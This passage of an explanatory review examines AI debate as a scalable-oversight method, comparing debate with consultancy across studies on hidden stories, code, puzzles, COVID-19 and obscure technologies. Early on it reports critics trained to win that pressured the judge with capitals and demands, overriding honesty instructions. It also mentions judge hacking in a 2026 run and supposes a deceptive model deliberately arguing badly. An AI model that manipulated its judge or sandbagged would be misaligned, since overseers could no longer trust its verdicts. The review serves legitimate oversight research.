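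Even with the cap, critics resorted to bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. Some had instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them. The team argue that this is acceptable because developers would keep only the generator's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. This is a reasonable defence of their method, but in making it they give up the idea that better persuasion makes the debate itself more truthful.

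The DeepMind and Arcadia results also differ on whether the critic needs to improve. Arcadia found that an ordinary critic provided nearly all the benefit, but the DeepMind team's preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs without a critic. One possible reason is that a generator in training has time to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas selecting among 50 solutions gives it little chance to do so.

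Another DeepMind test bears more directly on whether truth is easier to argue. The team rewarded a critic when the judge's verdict matched the answer key, whether the critic had attacked the solution or supported it. The critic improved only slowly. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, so the model could recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it. The team suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. A critic of a mathematical solution has to get a weaker model to follow the reasoning, whereas a debater in the 2024 debates could often settle a dispute with one verified quote.

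## The main objection: the gain may depend on the hidden text and a weak comparison

Debaters could have helped the judge by supplying quotes from a story it hadn't read, or by explaining reasoning it couldn't have worked out alone. A supervisor who has all the evidence but can't understand it unaided needs the explanation. Critics suspect that Khan and colleagues mostly measured the effect of the quotes. They also think consultancy is too weak a comparison, because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

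### Quotes or reasoning

When the model judge could read the story, it scored 92.5%. It could evidently do the reasoning and lacked only the text, so the task doesn't test whether debate helps a judge with questions beyond its ability.

The model judge did worse when Khan and colleagues removed the quotes, and best when debaters could use only quotes. Removing the quotes also hurt the judge's performance in consultancy. Khan and colleagues suggest that free-text arguments make it easier to defend a wrong answer. They kept these arguments because people find such debates more natural to read and real uses of debate would include them.

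On these questions, the debaters' own words lowered the judge's accuracy. But access to quotes can't explain why debate beat consultancy, because consultants could quote the story too. The difference is that both sides choose quotes in a debate, so an opponent can supply the line that a consultant would leave out. The experiment didn't compare debate with a neutral model that picks the most relevant passages. If judges did as well with those passages, the benefit would come from finding the right passages, and the contest between debaters would add nothing.

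The authors limit their results to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without that evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right. They suggest that debates about mathematics might need simulators, and that debates about physics could rest on experimental data. They offer no equivalent for knowledge a model gained in training, which is often hard to cite or check.

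### What happened when nothing was hidden

Appendix C describes the earlier trials in which the judge saw the same material as the debaters. GPT-4 served as both debater and judge on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than one model answering alone with the best of several prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

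GPT-4 already scored above 70% on these benchmarks, so Khan et al. also tried GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions on which it scored below 40%. There the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case. They also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, but it was no more accurate on MMLU after reading debates between GPT-4 debaters than without them.

Khan et al. suggest, as one explanation, that the debaters often conceded because their training had favoured honesty. Changing the prompts didn't stop this. The concessions make these benchmarks poor tests of debate, but they can't explain the low scores, since they should raise accuracy.

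Their other explanation fits better. Weak judges deliberated poorly, and trivial points on one side could mislead them. A debate can lead such a judge to the wrong answer on a question it would have answered correctly alone. The authors thought the set-up was worth trying again with the next generation of models.

### An adviser that picks its own answer

Unlike a consultant, a real assistant usually recommends its own best answer. In March 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the model chooses an answer and argues for it. This is a harder baseline for debate to beat, because a capable model usually chooses correctly.

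Let a be how often the adviser picks the right answer. As before, p and q are how often the judge agrees with a right and a wrong adviser. Then

accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

In ordinary consultancy, the adviser argues for the correct answer half the time (a = ½). In Fleming's small replication, the judge believed the adviser 97.5% of the time when it argued for the correct answer (p) and 67.5% of the time when it argued for the wrong one (q), so the judge's accuracy was 65%. GPT-4 Turbo answered 85% of the same questions correctly when it could read the story. If it had argued for the answers it chose, the judge's accuracy would have been about 88%, compared with the 82.5% that Fleming measured after debate. This assumes that p and q would stay the same. But even if the judge had believed every wrong answer, accuracy would have been about 83% with p unchanged.

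So debate's advantage in that replication depends on an adviser who is wrong far more often than the model would be if it chose which answer to defend. The defence is that oversight is meant for this case, since a deceptive model could choose the wrong answer on the questions that matter most. With Fleming's figures, open consultancy is less accurate than debate once the adviser is right less than about 77% of the time. A supervisor without an answer key can't measure how often the adviser is right, but in a debate with assigned sides, one debater always defends the right answer.

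That defence also has a gap, because Khan and colleagues tested only models with a tendency towards honesty. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A deceptive model might argue badly on purpose when arguing for the right answer. Assigned consultancy imitates a dishonest adviser, but the 2024 debates didn't include a debater that was trying to lose.

### The dispute over the title and abstract

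When the authors announced the paper online, one reader liked it but thought the abstract overstated the findings. In the abstract, the authors wrote that debate "consistently helps" judges, but did not mention that the result came from one dataset and from debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. The reader also wanted the negative results in the main text. One author agreed that the abstract needed more caveats and promised to add them.

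The abstract on the conference proceedings site contains neither caveat, but the one in the later arXiv PDF has both. Khan and colleagues now begin the main finding with "On the QuALITY comprehension task" and write that the judges lack the necessary information "but are otherwise as capable". The negative results are still in the appendix.

A second reader objected to the title because "Leads" sounds like a general law, and suggested "Led" instead. This reader worried that people in AI governance who saw only the title would conclude that persuasive AI is good for the truth. The first reader defended the title, saying that titles have little room and often state the idea a paper supports. The authors didn't change it. The objection is stronger now, because one of the 2026 training experiments ended in judge hacking.

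### Tests on other questions

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (July 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind study also led by Zachary Kenton, was the first large test beyond hidden stories. It covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, according to the summary by Carro and colleagues. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The conclusion therefore depends on the baseline, because assigned consultancy can mislead a judge so badly that debate beats it even when debate is no better than letting the judge answer alone.

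Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a real controversy, COVID-19, with 34 judges who held mainstream views about it and 34 who were sceptical. The debaters received web pages supporting each side and could cite them. The judges saw the arguments and citations but not the pages, and the study compared debate with assigned consultancy, so it kept both features that critics object to.

It did record what judges believed beforehand. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.4. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers chose 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. This may have inflated debate's advantage, although the judges'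 accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than before the consultancies.

The published breakdown also allows a rough estimate for open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own side. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong, so judge accuracy would have matched debate's 70.1% if the consultant chose correctly about 70% of the time. GPT-4o, with web sources to consult, may well have chosen correctly that often.

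Rahman and colleagues used only models as judges for claims about climate change. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when a consultant was wrong, while debate gave steadier results.

### Code and puzzles with the problem in view

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both features. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and the baseline was open consultancy. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model from the same company, then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids.

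The researchers didn't score the judges by plain accuracy, because a judge that approves everything looks good when most solutions are correct. They used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that it approved. The team calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the two scores to get the macro-F1. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 42%.

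The last column of the table shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
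| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by getting the judge to reject wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims rather than check them. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more. The researchers call it a hypothesis that debate helps when both conditions hold, since the evidence is only five pairings. They later added mathematics problems, where debate helped in two of three pairings, including the gpt-oss pair that had gained nothing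 on code.

The size of the gain depended on how weak the judge was. When the team replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a model as large as the debaters, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scores barely changed, but the stronger judge did much better in consultancy. A simpler prompt for the original judge cut the gain to 7.3 points. Extra text alone doesn't explain the remaining gain, because hearing a second independent consultant didn't significantly improve this judge's score.

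This is the best evidence so far that debate can help without hidden text or forced lying, but it supports a much smaller protocol than the one in the 2024 paper, because one opening critique did as well as a full debate with rebuttals. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge may mostly have adopted the verdict of a better model. That is useful when the critic is honest, but it is weak evidence about overseeing a critic that can't be trusted, because nobody in the experiment had to defend an answer they thought was false.

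### People and little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues again assigned the sides in both debate and consultancy, but used no hidden document. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false statements about ten technologies that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges saw the two statements and answered before and after reading the arguments.

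Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply that there were only about 92 debate judges, so their final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing or than the score after consultancy. There is firmer evidence that debate judges corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

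Model judges started with much higher accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The team also told some judges to hold false beliefs, which gave debate more errors to correct, but the results were still mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten percentage points when half its runs began from a false belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Some models may simply have been following the instruction to hold the belief.

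Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would explain why the model judges in 2024, who knew nothing of the stories, gained much more than these did. It may also explain the human result, since few participants would have known as much about mirror life as the debaters did. These judges had to take the debaters' facts on trust because no program verified quotes. Their 57.6% is far below the 88% of 2024, which is consistent with verified quotes having contributed much to the 2024 result, although the judges, questions and debaters also differed.
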